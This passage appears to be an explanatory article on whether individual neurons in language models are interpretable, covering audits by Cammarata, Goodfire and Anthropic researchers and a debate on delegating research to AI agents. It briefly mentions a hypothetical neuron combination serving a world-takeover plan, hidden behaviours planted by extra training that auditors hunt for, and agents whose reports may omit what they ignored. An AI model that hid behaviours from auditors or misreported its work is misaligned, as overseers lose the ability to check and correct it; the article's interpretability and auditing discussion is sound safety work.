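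Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He and other researchers had used it for years as evidence that networks combine concepts arbitrarily. When he looked at the same images again for a single common feature, he saw that they all contained a V shape. The neuron also responds to pool tables and fox faces, but not to a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann.

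Agents are well suited to some of this work. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. *I Can See Everything* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his explanation: after decoding the strings and translating the Bengali, he found "pr" again. Few people can read either by eye, but a language model can decode the strings and translate the Bengali in seconds. A one-shot labeller lists the three kinds of text without looking for a common cause, whereas an investigator who suspects there is one will keep looking.

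The risk of this habit is that a clever reader can find something in common among almost any set of examples, and an agent told to look for a common feature will usually report one. An explanation that only connects examples after the fact is untested. The V-shape explanation is convincing because it also predicts which images should leave the neuron inactive.

### How much the new figures show

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many of the weak activations are examined and on what counts as one job. He would have preferred not to give an overall score, but early readers wanted a rough number.

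Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and different measures. Even for GPT-2 XL, where the model is the same, the 2023 project used an automated score for how well an explanation predicted activations, while the 70% is a judgement about meaning. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so a bigger sample would do little to settle disagreements about the 70%, which are about the definition.

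Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made this objection. According to an IBTimes UK article (2026) about the dispute over the essay, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

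Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, the Hindustan Times reported. In his deliberately silly example, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. More agents won't easily solve this. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and having an agent study all of them individually would cost between $120,000 and $522,000 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices. But there are 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a dangerous combination might involve more than two.

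Goodfire's follow-up work partly answers the objection about definitions by testing descriptions instead of counting meanings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. In a test similar to the 2023 ablation score, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the activity. Models could also write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

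The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which rarely exposes an overly broad description. The 73% is more informative, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify focusing on these by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic. None of this rules out cases like Nanda's pointed objects and socks, because a rare combination would barely affect the average loss.

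### Looking at what a neuron writes

In November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic came at the question from the output side. An MLP neuron adds its activation, a single number a, multiplied by a fixed vector w to the residual stream:

contribution = a × w

A neuron can only push the residual stream along one line, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on two otherwise unrelated passages, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", but the automatic description of what activates it does not mention the name.

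Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add unrelated concepts on different occasions, but only one at a time, as the "John" neuron arguably does. The result is therefore compatible with Nanda's complaint that some of Cammarata's examples look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

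Superposition in neurons has also been questioned on theoretical grounds. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model probably compresses many features into the residual stream, where space is limited, but that doing the same in the MLP neurons would create too much interference.

The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), divides the work roughly as the costs suggest. For each neuron, the study starts with an automatic description, the passages that activate the neuron most and a readout of what it adds to the output. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search uses this material to pick promising neurons, and the researchers then measure how well those neurons work. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well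 than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. A wrong description does limited harm because the measurements show when a chosen neuron doesn't work.

### How much should researchers leave to agents?

Some safety researchers want people to keep choosing the questions and directing the work as it happens, not only to review the results. A finished report does not show which ideas the agent ignored or where it changed course. Open-ended research also has no fixed target to measure progress against, so a small early misjudgement can misdirect every later experiment. On this view, the field needs better tools for following what a group of agents is doing and intervening at the decisions that matter.

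Others think this effort addresses weaknesses of current models and will be obsolete with the next generation. Specialized frameworks for agents have tended not to last long. If agents acquire good judgement and report honestly, there is little reason to steer them through a custom interface. Restricting them to the assigned question could also be a mistake, since researchers often succeed by finding a more important question than the one they started with.

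Goodfire is somewhere in between. It expects many of the failures it describes to disappear as models improve. It advises against building too much infrastructure just for agents, because clear documentation and well-written code help both people and agents. But it also says that the most ambitious questions can't be reduced to a checklist, and that agents leave promising leads unexplored because they lack guidance or intuition.

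The two camps are partly talking about different structures. Some structures make up for an agent's lack of ability, such as a tool that helps it remember its findings or a function that stops it from mixing up array dimensions, and these will probably become unnecessary as agents improve. Others, such as a complete record of the experiments, a planted effect or a repeat by a separate agent, show whether the work was good, and greater ability doesn't replace them.

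Researchers can find out which structures are obsolete by removing them. Khan and colleagues did this with HYVE's observation and validation steps, and found that both clearly helped two of their four models. Repeating the test with each new model would take little work and would show when a step no longer helps. The choice of questions is harder to test this way, because there is no established right question to compare against.
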